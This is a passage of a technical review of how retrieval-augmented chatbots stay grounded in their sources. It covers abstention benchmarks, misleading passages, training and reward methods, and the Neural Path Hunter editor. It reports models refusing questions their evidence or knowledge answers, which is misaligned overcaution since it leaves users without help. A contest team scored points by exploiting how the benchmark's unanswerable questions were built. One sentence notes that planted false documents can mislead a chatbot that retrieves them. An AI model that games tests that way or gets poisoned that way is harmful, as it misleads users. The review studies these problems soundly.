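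Joren and colleagues' alternative combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. A logistic regression estimates the risk that an answer is wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 otherwise, and the weights $\beta$ come from earlier answers. With illustrative weights of 2, −3 and −1, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 has a 20% risk of being wrong if the text is sufficient and a 40% risk if it isn't.

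The developer then sets the highest acceptable risk. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $w$ points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the risk is below $1/(1+w)$. At $w=2$ the limit is one third, so the system would answer in the first case and abstain in the second. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on answered questions by up to about 10 percentage points, but the gain varied widely and there was none for Gemma on MuSiQue.

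### Searching again before giving up

Two early systems checked retrieved text and acted on the result. In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai and colleagues trained a model to produce special tokens that record whether it should search, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports what the model has written. Yan and colleagues' *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (CRAG, 2024) left the generator unchanged and added a small model to grade the passages. When the grade was poor, the system discarded the passages and searched the web. A relevant passage may still not contain enough to answer the question, as with the passage on the causes of the 404 error. Current models can check for sufficiency when prompted, without special training.

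*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that builds this check into a search loop. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions after knee surgery. The first search finds the medications and the diet. A component compares the question, the retrieved text and a draft reply, detects that allergies are missing, and suggests a search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system repeats this until the retrieved text covers the whole question.

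The company tested the product on 824 questions that require several facts. It answered 90.1% correctly, although it also had to work out which of four document collections to search. Accuracy on factual tests was up to 34% higher than with standard RAG. These are the company's own figures, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct, not whether the retrieved text supported them. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the system behaves when the collections lack the answer. Each additional search gives the system another chance to find the evidence, or to find text that only resembles it.

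### Unanswerable questions in conversation

*MTRAG* tests abstention in the middle of a conversation. Annotators at IBM chatted with a live retrieval system, corrected its passages and rewrote its replies where necessary. They produced 110 conversations based on Wikipedia, a finance forum, government websites and technical documentation. Each of the 842 tasks gives the model a conversation up to one of the user's questions, and the model must reply to that question. A question counts as unanswerable if the annotator found no relevant passages.

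In one test, the models received the correct passages for answerable questions and no passages for the 55 unanswerable ones. Their instructions included the exact words to use if the documents contained no answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions for which the models replied that the documents contained no answer.

| Model | Admitted having no answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% |
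| GPT-4o-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20% |
| Command-R+ | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0% |

All of the models answered more than half of the questions, even though they had clear instructions and no evidence. Llama 70B's result is less impressive than it looks because the model also declined too many questions that it could have answered.

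Partly answerable questions cause subtler errors. In one conversation, a user asks how many films Doctor Strange appears in. The passages mention several but don't give a total. GPT-4o's list included *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, which is correct but isn't mentioned in any of the passages. The human-edited reference reply sensibly begins by admitting that it has no exact count, but then lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* as a film, although the passage refers to the comic. Even careful editors can make such mistakes, so a reference reply isn't always a reliable standard.

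None of the models in the earlier test handled unanswerable questions well, but Rosenthal and colleagues found that some newer ones, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-V3, often responded with "I don't know." Most of the other models they tested still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

The two benchmarks led to a public contest, SemEval-2026 Task 8. As Meng and Ilvovsky describe it, systems retrieve passages in Task A, write a reply from supplied passages in Task B, and do both in Task C. The score is the harmonic mean of three measures: overlap with the reference reply and passages, a language model's rating, and faithfulness to the passages. A system earns full marks for declining an unanswerable question and none for declining an answerable one.

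*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won Task B against 25 other teams. Seven models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini picked the one most faithful to the passages. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the organisers' best baseline. But on answerable questions alone, it barely beat its best single model (0.785 against 0.782).

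The winners also used the fact that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Whenever the passages were missing, the team replaced the reply with "I don't have an answer" and earned full marks, without the system having to read any text. This would not work in a real chatbot, whose retriever returns the closest passages it has, even when none of them answers the question. The contest result is therefore weak evidence that the system can recognise insufficient text.

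Task C is closer to real use. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, report a score of 0.324 for their system. Its three measures were 0.249, 0.270 and 0.651, and their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.249}+\frac{1}{0.270}+\frac{1}{0.651}}\approx0.324$$

The language model rated the replies highly, but a harmonic mean stays close to the lowest values. The faithfulness score was 0.270, which suggests that a reply can seem good to a judge and still have little support in the passages.

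Asking the user for clarification proved harder than abstaining. The winning system scored only 0.37 on the contest's 78 underspecified questions, which have several possible meanings. Picking the most faithful reply may have lowered this score, because a confident answer to one reading can be entirely faithful to the passages, while a request for clarification makes no claims to check. Rosenthal and colleagues' reference replies answer each reading if there are two or three, list the readings and ask for more information if there are four to eight, and ask an open question if there are more. Showing GLM-4.6, one of the seven models, four sample replies instead of a longer set of instructions raised its score on these questions from 0.34 to 0.38.

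### When a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge

Retrieved text can contain enough information to answer a question and still contradict the answer the model would have given without it. Suppose a model learned in training that a library closes at eight, but the library's page now lists six. The model would be wrong to answer "eight" if the page is correct, or "six" if the page is mistaken.

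*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) describes two studies of how models handle passages that contradict their parametric knowledge. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that models readily follow such passages if they are coherent and convincing. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues had swapped names in passages and found that models tended to answer from parametric knowledge, a result that Xie and colleagues traced to the crude edits.

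When the text was sufficient to answer the question, the five models Joren and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to 3% to 25% of the questions. This range is a rough upper limit on how often models ignore a correct passage, because some of the errors came from misreading the text or from errors in the text itself.

Adopting a false passage is more common. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou altered the answers in texts about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The six models replaced their own correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth and more often when they had been less confident in their original answer. Anyone who can add to the documents a chatbot retrieves from can exploit this tendency by planting false ones.

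Setiawan tested whether an instruction to abstain helps. He took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) five passages for each. In the missing condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In the misleading condition, one passage was changed to support a false answer. For example, one passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and Setiawan replaced her name with Anne Archer. He could make such a swap for 532 of the questions.

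When explicitly instructed to abstain if the text was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. The table compares this instruction with other methods, with results averaged over models and question sets. Of the questions that the model could answer correctly from good passages, the last column gives the share it declined when two of the five passages lacked the answer.

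| Method | Answered with false passage | Answered with correct passages | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Also abstain if the text is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the model's own answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's own answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

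Reasoning about sufficiency hardly helped, as one would expect from Joren and colleagues' definition, because the edited passage contains enough information to answer the question even though it is wrong.

The methods in the last two rows first ask the model for an answer without passages and, if the model is confident enough, use that answer as a check. They blocked most answers from false passages but also about half of the answers that the models could have got right. If one question in twenty came with a false passage, comparing the two answers would prevent about 1.4 answers from false passages per hundred questions and lose about 44 other answers. Some of those 44 would have been wrong, but the trade-off is still poor. Both methods also fail when the model's own answer is the same false answer as the passage's.

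It is debatable whether the models did anything wrong. Without passages, they answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so most of the time they had no better knowledge to set against the false passage, and the other four passages didn't contradict it. A person in that position would probably have believed it too. In one test from Ming and colleagues' *FaithEval* (2024), models even score by following deliberately false text, because the test measures faithfulness to the text. The same answers would be marked wrong in a test of factuality.

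Contradictions between passages are common, and a system can detect them. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of the text retrieved from the web contains conflicting information. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction and abstained in every task with contradictory passages, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. For false statements in a single source, a second search in an independent source is probably a more promising remedy than a more cautious generator.

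### Instructing the model to use only its sources

The easiest way to keep replies to the evidence is to add a sentence to the prompt. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this on three-part questions where the reference text covered one, two or all of the parts. In one case, the text stated that a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge and that family members have the same access to healthcare as the main applicant, but it gave no information on what the payment covers. A reply that healthcare is free for the whole family would sound plausible, but the text doesn't support it.

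The added sentence told the model to answer only from the reference text and to admit when the text didn't cover part of the question. Mohammadi tested two models on 30 cases, five times each. A language model judged whether the text supported each part of every reply, and a stronger one then repeated the scoring. The table gives the first judge's scores for parts the text didn't cover, and both judges' scores for unsupported claims the model added to a covered part.

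| Model | Added sentence | Claims on uncovered parts | Claims added to covered parts | The same, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 71% | 25% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 90% | 26% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Mohammadi's one-sentence instruction nearly eliminated made-up answers to the uncovered parts, whereas models in *MTRAG* mostly ignored a similar instruction. Newer training may explain some of the difference, at least for Claude. Mohammadi's instruction also asked the model to acknowledge gaps part by part, so it didn't have to choose between answering and refusing.

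Most of the remaining errors overstated the source text. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "No". Such errors are serious for an applicant with a score of 6.0 whose chosen programme would accept it, and they are hard to detect. In the last round of hand checks, Mohammadi agreed with the first judge on 20 of 30 parts and with the stronger one on 22. One researcher ran this pilot and wrote the cases, scoring rules and hand labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop on uncovered parts is too large for that to matter much.

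Developers can also require a citation for every factual statement. The system numbers the passages, the model puts a number after each claim, and a program can remove or flag sentences without one. Users can then check each claim against its cited passage, and unsupported additions are easier to spot. However, a model can still cite a passage that doesn't support the claim.

### Training on faithful dialogues

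A model learns from its training conversations how closely to follow a source. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues checked the replies in several standard sets of human conversations against the text each writer had received. More than 60% of the replies contained something the text didn't support. The knowledge-graph conversations described earlier similarly contained unsupported entities.

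These writers were trying to have a pleasant conversation, so they added opinions, personal experiences and things they remembered. Someone with a passage about golden retrievers might write, "I grew up with two of them, and they're the best dogs for children." That is natural for a person, but a chatbot that learns to write such sentences will make up personal experiences. The study found that models trained on these conversations added unsupported content even more often than the people had.

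Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues then built *FaithDial* (2022) by rewriting conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset that Shuster and colleagues had used. Annotators replaced unsupported replies with ones that followed from the passage. If the passage didn't answer the user's question, the new reply could admit this and offer related information from it. Training on these conversations therefore gives a model examples of both faithful replies and ways to admit that it doesn't have an answer. The team also used the edited replies to train a critic that detects unsupported ones.

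Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data can make a model abstain less often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with retrieved text. They changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions whose text was insufficient. After training, the model abstained on 2.0% of questions, down from 9.2%, and answered 56.8% wrongly, up from 44.2%.

The makeup of the training data is a likely explanation. Only about 44% of the questions in the source data had sufficient text, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 examples did not. After the 400 replacements, about 720 examples still paired insufficient text with a definite answer, so the training set had more examples of answering without evidence than of abstaining. Labelling all the insufficient examples might have worked better, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

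### Rewarding grounded replies

Reinforcement learning lets a model write its own replies and adjusts its weights according to a score. If the score measures only whether the answer is correct, a model can get a high score by guessing correctly, or with a correct answer that includes unsupported details.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both correct answers given without evidence and invented answers to questions that the text doesn't cover. Its multi-stage reward requires the model to judge whether the text is sufficient, extract the key evidence, and then answer or explicitly abstain. Different retrievers supply the training texts, which produces both sufficient and insufficient examples without manual labelling.

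Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, add a penalty for suspected hallucination. In their example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the passage gives 1889. One reply gives the year and adds that the building work required 2.5 million rivets, which the passage doesn't mention. The reward for a reply is

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{task}}-\lambda H$$

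where $R_{\text{task}}$ is F1 against the correct answer, $H$ is a risk score between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. The score comes from a critic that looks at how strongly certain attention heads, the units that carry out attention, respond while the model processes its answer. Three components, which plan the query, select the passages and write the answer, all learn from the same reward.

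On RAGTruth, a test with human labels for unsupported text, the system gave fewer answers with at least one unsupported claim than the strongest earlier system of this type. The share of such answers was lower by 10.7 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 5.6 with Llama3-8B and 3.3 with Llama2-13B. Average scores for correct answers also rose.

The improvement in support is surprising because the critic learned from true and false answers to general questions, without any passages, so it never compares a reply with the evidence. It may detect signs that the model is making something up, whether or not a passage is present. The training may also favour shorter answers, which contain fewer claims and so are less likely to include an unsupported one. Such a critic would probably miss a confident, true statement that the passages don't support.

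### More refusals and duller replies

A model that strictly follows an instruction to answer only from retrieved documents can be less useful than one given no documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages with this instruction, and it abstained in all 147 runs. Without passages, and with a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Even ordinary search results lowered its accuracy by about six points. When asked which team the American footballer Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

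Whether this is a fault depends on the chatbot's purpose. A fan who asks about Kaepernick would prefer an answer from the model's parametric knowledge to a refusal. Refusing is better when a customer asks about a refund, because the model's parametric knowledge of one shop's policy is unreliable. A general assistant could use both parametric knowledge and its sources, and mark which statements come from the sources.

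Models can also be too cautious and decline questions that the evidence does answer. *LIT-RAGBench* found that Claude Sonnet 4, which was very good at noticing contradictions, also abstained when a valid answer was possible. In Mohammadi's test, the added sentence made Llama 3.1 8B withhold 7% of the parts that the text covered, up from 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the stronger model, withheld none under the same instruction, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a small effect.

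Staying close to the source can also make conversation dull, as the lower engagement ratings in Shuster and colleagues' experiments showed. *FaithDial* suggests that this loss is avoidable. Human raters found replies from models trained on its rewritten conversations more engaging than those from models trained on the originals, perhaps because the annotators had to keep the conversation going while removing what the passage didn't support.

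## Correcting a drafted reply with a knowledge graph

A model can have the right facts in its prompt and still write something those facts don't support. Neural Path Hunter, which Dziri and colleagues built in 2021, corrects the finished draft. It marks doubtful names, searches a knowledge graph for better ones and substitutes them. A developer can therefore add it to an existing chatbot without retraining the chatbot.

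### Wrong names in the drafts

The design followed from the GPT-2 study in the first section, which covered 1,500 replies under five decoding settings. The table gives the percentage of replies that a majority of annotators marked as containing each kind of hallucination. The annotators judged whether a reply was supported, not whether it was true. In nucleus sampling, the model draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

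| Decoding setting | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 |
| Beam search | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, 90% share | 25.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 31.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, 50% share | 23.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 33.0 |
| Top-k sampling, 20 likeliest tokens | 28.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 |

Most hallucinations were extrinsic under every setting, and the typical error was a wrong name, such as Jay Roach as the director of *Titanic*.

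Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, ran a similar study with 200 replies per setting and found similar hallucination rates, from 21% to 37%. They also sorted the errors into finer categories, the most common of which was naming someone or something similar to the correct entity, such as Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan. When the model always generated the most likely next token, these errors made up about half of all hallucinations.

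Both studies used OpenDialKG, a collection of 15,673 conversations about films, books, sport and music, written by pairs of crowdworkers (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019). One worker opened a conversation about a given entity. The other saw a list of facts one or two links away from that entity, picked the most natural ones and used them in a reply. The facts came from a part of Freebase with about 1.19 million triples on 100,813 entities. The collection records which facts each writer picked, so researchers can compare a reply with its intended evidence. Dziri and colleagues kept only the replies with such a record, of which there were about 29,000.

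Some of the 54.80% of replies that name entities found in neither the conversation nor the 1-hop subgraph are not faulty, because the writers could also choose facts two links away. The faulty replies affect both chatbots that learn from these conversations and the component that Dziri and colleagues trained to detect unsupported names.

### Training a critic on artificial errors

The critic takes the conversation, the facts and the reply as input and labels each word of the reply as supported or unsupported. It is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model that reads a whole text at once, with further training for this task.

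Nobody had labelled replies word by word, so Dziri and colleagues created artificial errors by altering human replies. To imitate extrinsic hallucinations, they replaced a name with another of the same type (one person with another, for example) that appeared in neither the subgraph nor the conversation. To imitate intrinsic hallucinations, they swapped the subject and the object, so that "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" became "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". Replaced names made up 60% of the artificial errors and swaps made up 40%.

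The critic's test set was 500 GPT-2 replies in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. A critic trained only on swaps reached an F1 of 37.7, and one trained only on replaced names reached 55.8. Training on both kinds of error raised F1 to 70.4. The precision of this combined version was 83.05%, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Its recall was 61.02%, so it missed about two in five of the unsupported words.

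The training data may explain some of the misses. Dziri and colleagues treated every unaltered human reply as supported, although more than half of them name unsupported entities. The critic therefore learned to accept some of the additions it should flag. The artificial errors may also be too easy, because a randomly chosen person rarely resembles the right one as closely as Spielberg resembles Nolan. Das and colleagues trained detectors on eight kinds of artificial error. The detector for look-alike names, the most common error, had a reply-level F1 of 75, while the other seven scored between 87 and 91.

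### Turning a blank into a query

In the Roald Dahl example from the first section, GPT-2's draft reads, "Yes he did. He also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man." The critic flags both titles, and the editor replaces each with a blank.

A masked language model, trained to fill blanks using the words on either side, then reads the conversation, the facts and the reply. For each blank $i$, it produces a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ that reflects what would fit there. The words "he also wrote" before the blank and the earlier discussion of books should both push this vector towards book titles.

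A second model, GPT-2, turns $\mathbf{h}_i$ into a query:

$$\mathbf{q}_i=\text{LM}\left(W[\mathbf{e}_{i-1};\mathbf{h}_i]\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{i-1}$ is the vector of the entity the editor chose for the previous blank, the semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and the matrix $W$ brings the result back to the right length. The search for the second title can therefore depend on the first. A wrong first choice can also lead to an error in the second search, and training does little to reduce this risk because it always supplies the correct previous entity.

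### Scoring entities with DistMult

The editor compares the query with entities in the k-hop subgraph around a context entity, here Roald Dahl. It uses DistMult, a formula that Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) tested in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* as a way to predict missing triples. DistMult normally gives every entity and every relation a vector, multiplies the three vectors of a triple position by position and adds up the products. In Neural Path Hunter the query takes the place of the relation:

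$$s(c,q,o)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}c_j\,q_j\,o_j$$

Here $c$ is the context entity, $o$ is a candidate, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in each vector. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses three. Suppose Dahl's vector is (1, 2, 1), a blank after "he also wrote" gives the query (2, 1, 0), and a blank after "he was born in" gives the query (0, 0, 2).

| Candidate | Vector | Score after "he also wrote" | Score after "he was born in" |
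|---|---|---|---|
| *The BFG* | (2, 1, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| *You Only Live Twice* | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Cardiff | (0, 1, 3) | 2 | 6 |

For the first query, *The BFG* scores 1 × 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 × 1 = 6. The editor picks the candidate with the highest score, so it puts *The BFG* in the first kind of blank and Cardiff in the second.

In the actual example, the five best-scoring triples led to *The BFG*, *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, *You Only Live Twice*, *James and the Giant Peach* and *Tales of the Unexpected*. The edited reply was "Yes he did. He also wrote The BFG and Charlie and the Chocolate Factory." Both statements are true and agree with the graph.

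DistMult gives the same score when the subject and object are swapped, so it can't distinguish "Dahl wrote *The BFG*" from "*The BFG* wrote Dahl". *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) calls this a severe limitation, because most relations hold in only one direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledged the weakness, but DistMult still beat four other formulas on a Freebase test, ranking the right entity in the top ten 57.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the next best. The weakness probably matters less in Neural Path Hunter, which computes a new query for each blank instead of using one fixed vector per relation, so the query can in principle reflect which way the relation runs in the sentence.

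### Training the search

For training, Dziri and colleagues blanked out every name in the human replies, so each blank had a known answer. The search then learned to score the triple with the right entity, $t$, above triples with wrong entities, $t'_1$ to $t'_n$. Let $f$ be a positive number that rises with the DistMult score, such as its exponential. The standard contrastive loss, as *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) defines it, is

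$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\log\frac{f(t)}{f(t)+\sum_{j}f(t'_j)}=-\log f(t)+\log\Big(f(t)+\sum_{j}f(t'_j)\Big)$$

Training lowers the loss by raising the right entity's share of the total. The Neural Path Hunter paper has a minus sign before the second logarithm where a plus sign should be. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the printed version would reward high scores for wrong entities. Suppose $f$ is 5 for the right entity and 3 and 2 for two wrong ones. If the 3 rises to 30, the standard loss correctly rises from 0.69 to 2.00, but the printed version falls from −3.91 to −5.22.

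The full training objective adds half of this contrastive loss to the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Without the contrastive loss, the search ranked the right entity first for 2% of the blanks in human test replies, compared with 73% for the full system. The full system ranked the right entity in its top three 92% of the time.

The choice of wrong entities also matters. Dziri and colleagues drew 50 for each blank from the neighbourhood of the context entity, using a method from *Structure Aware Negative Sampling in Knowledge Graphs* (2020). Entities from the same neighbourhood tend to be harder to tell apart, so the search learns finer distinctions from them. When the wrong entities came from unrelated conversations in the same training batch, the right entity ranked first only 42% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a batch held 16 examples and so supplied fewer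 wrong entities.

Adding information about the whole graph made the search worse. When Dziri and colleagues used entity vectors from a network that passes information along the graph's links, the right entity ranked first only 13% of the time. Vectors taken directly from GPT-2 worked much better, probably because GPT-2 also produces the queries, which makes queries and entities easier to compare.

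### What the edits achieved

Dziri and colleagues applied the editor to three chatbots. GPT2-KG is GPT-2 with the relevant triples in its input. AdapterBot adds small trainable modules to a fixed conversational model. GPT2-KE learned facts from a graph during training. For each chatbot, annotators judged the original and edited versions of 200 replies that the critic had flagged.

| Chatbot | Hallucinated before | Hallucinated after | Fluent before | Fluent after |
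|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 97.5% | 56.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| AdapterBot | 95.5% | 59.0% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT2-KE | 97.0% | 58.5% | 91.5% | 86.0% |

The first column shows that the critic was nearly always right when it flagged a reply. Its precision was higher on replies than on single words, where it was 83%, because a flagged reply counts as hallucinated if it contains even one real error. Editing reduced the number of hallucinated replies by only about two fifths and lowered fluency by a few points.

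The comparison may somewhat overstate the editor's benefit. Annotators judged the drafts against the triples supplied with the conversation, but for edited replies they also saw the path the editor had retrieved. A draft that named one of Dahl's other books could therefore count as hallucinated for lack of a triple, while an edited reply naming the same book would come with evidence. The drop is too large for this difference to explain all of it, at least in cases like *The Time Machine*, where the original claim was false.

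The abstract reports a 20.35% improvement in FeQA, an automatic measure of how well a reply agrees with its evidence. The paper's conclusion describes this as an improvement over GPT-2, but the scores for the three chatbots contradict this.

| Chatbot | FeQA before | FeQA after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 26.54 | 28.98 | 9.2% |
| AdapterBot | 23.11 | 27.21 | 17.7% |
| GPT2-KE | 19.54 | 26.21 | 34.1% |

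The headline figure matches the average gain across the three chatbots, about 20.35%, but GPT-2 with the triples in its input gained only 9%. The paper's other headline figure, a 39.98% improvement in human evaluation, likewise matches the average reduction across the three chatbots. The chatbot with the lowest score before editing gained the most, perhaps because its replies had more errors to correct.

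Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) found smaller gains when they later reran Neural Path Hunter as a comparison for their own system in *RHO (ρ)*. FeQA rose from 39.60 to 40.83 for GPT-2, a relative gain of 3%, and from 39.00 to 42.41 for BART, a gain of 9%. Their GPT-2 scores were much higher than those in the original paper, so FeQA values from different studies are hard to compare. Annotators found that about 27% of the edited GPT-2 replies still contained hallucinations, but they did not rate unedited replies, so this figure does not show how much the editing helped.

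### Why the editor needs a critic

Dziri and colleagues tested skipping the critic, which misses many errors, and taking every name from the graph. The resulting replies scored worse than the unedited drafts. For GPT2-KG, FeQA fell from 26.54 to 18.23, and BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human reply, fell from 11.79 to 6.49. The other two chatbots also got worse on both measures.

An editor with an imperfect search has to leave most of the draft alone, as a rough calculation shows. If 15 of every 100 names in the drafts are wrong and the search finds the right entity 73% of the time, replacing every name would correct 11 names but introduce errors in 23 of the 85 that were already right. Given the critic's precision and recall, replacing only the names it flags would correct about 7 and introduce fewer than one error.

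### How much hallucination the editor removes

The human ratings cover only the replies that the critic flagged. To estimate the effect on all hallucinations, one can multiply the critic's recall by the reduction among GPT2-KG's flagged replies:

$$0.61\times0.42\approx0.26$$

By this estimate, the editor removes about 26% of hallucinations. The figure is rough because it assumes that both rates hold for all replies, and because it combines a recall measured on words with a reduction measured on replies. The critic probably catches a larger share of bad replies than of bad words, since a reply with two wrong names reaches the editor if the critic flags either one.

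Two other figures from the paper support this. The critic flagged 19.0% of GPT2-KG's replies, almost all of them correctly, and the annotators in the first study found hallucinations in 21.3% of replies under the same decoding rule. At those rates, the critic would have caught about 87% of the hallucinated replies, and the editor would have removed the hallucination from about 37% of them. These numbers come from different samples, so the true share removed could lie well outside the range between the two estimates. If it lies within that range, about 13 to 16 of every hundred replies would still contain a hallucination after editing, down from 21.

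### When a substitution goes wrong

Some errors remain because the critic misses them. When asked about *The Heart Is Deceitful Above All Things*, GPT-2 drafted, "Sure, it was written by Tony Kaye and stars Scarlett Johansson." The critic flagged only Johansson. The editor correctly replaced her with Jimmy Bennett but left in the unsupported claim that Kaye wrote it.

In other cases the critic is right, but the subgraph lacks the needed fact. A user who asked for a book similar to *Thirteen Reasons Why* got a draft that recommended "The Sea of Monsters by John Green", and the critic flagged Green. The subgraph covered *Thirteen Reasons Why* and its genre but didn't include *The Sea of Monsters*, which Rick Riordan wrote. The editor replaced Green with the best author it could find, Jay Asher, who wrote *Thirteen Reasons Why*, so the reply was still false. A better search would not have helped,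 because none of the candidates was right. The editor should have left the gap open or withdrawn the claim, but it has no way to abstain.

The best-scoring entity can be of the wrong type. In a conversation about the footballer Wayne Rooney, the draft named the wrong wife. The only triple in the evidence linked Rooney to his nationality, and the editor changed the reply to "Yes, he is married to United Kingdom." Dziri and colleagues suggest recording a type for each entity, so that the editor could reject a country where the sentence needs a person. Types would not have prevented the error about Jay Asher, because that sentence needs an author and he is one.

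The editor also changes names without changing the words between them. In the Dahl example, the top five candidates for the blank after "he also wrote" included *Tales of the Unexpected*, which the graph linked to him through the relation "TV regular appearance". Filling the blank with that title would have made a claim that the triple doesn't support. The editor also can't correct a draft that joins two suitable names with the wrong verb, such as one that says Dahl illustrated *The BFG*.

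A substitute entity can match the graph and still be a poor answer. Dahl wrote the screenplay for the James Bond film *You Only Live Twice*, so the triple that names him as its writer is correct, but the film would be little help to a user who enjoyed *The Witches* and wants another of his children's books. The score should favour entities that suit the conversation, but the method does not check whether the new reply answers the user.

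Editing the reply also leaves earlier mistakes in the conversation uncorrected. In one of the paper's examples of a successful edit, a user says that *Romeo and Juliet* is a favourite, and the other speaker replies, "The play was written by Kylie Scott," apparently confusing Shakespeare's play with Scott's novel *Play*. GPT-2 then credited Scott with *Richard III*, and the editor replaced that title with *Play*. The new reply matches the graph, but the conversation still attributes *Romeo and Juliet* to Scott.

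Sometimes a draft is true but unsupported because the graph is incomplete. Ji and colleagues describe a user who asks what else Judy Davis has appeared in. The human reply correctly names *The Ref* and *My Brilliant Career*, but the supplied facts list only *The Ref*. A critic that strictly required support from those facts would flag *My Brilliant Career*, and the editor would then replace a correct answer.

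### Text that depends on the wrong name

Replacing only a name can make the rest of the sentence false. Suppose the draft had read, "He also wrote *The Time Machine*, about an inventor who travels to the distant future." If the title were changed to *The BFG*, the description would be wrong. GPT-2's short replies rarely had this problem, but current chatbots often write several sentences about a person or work they name.

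One way to correct a drafted reply is to replace the first wrong fact with the correct one and have the model rewrite everything after it. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this on 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong one worked about as well, so part of the benefit seems to come from removing the original mistake, or simply from rewriting the text after it. An editor would also have to check the new text, since nearly half of the corrected answers still had later errors.

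### A graph that already fits the conversation

In the tests on OpenDialKG, Neural Path Hunter had help that a live chatbot would not have, because it could take its context entities from the triples that a person had chosen for each reply. For example, the sample input in Dziri and colleagues' published code pairs a question about the book *Crescendo* with a triple that names its author. By default, the code considers at most 100 neighbours of an entity.

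In a live conversation, nobody has chosen the right triples in advance. The system has to link names in the conversation to entities in the graph and decide how large a subgraph to search, and either step can exclude the right answer before scoring begins. Searching the whole graph would avoid some of these errors, but the editor would then have to pick one entity from about 100,000, a much harder search than the one in which it succeeded 73% of the time. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that conversations and graphs often don't match neatly, and they leave the larger search to future work.

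### Errors that involve no wrong name

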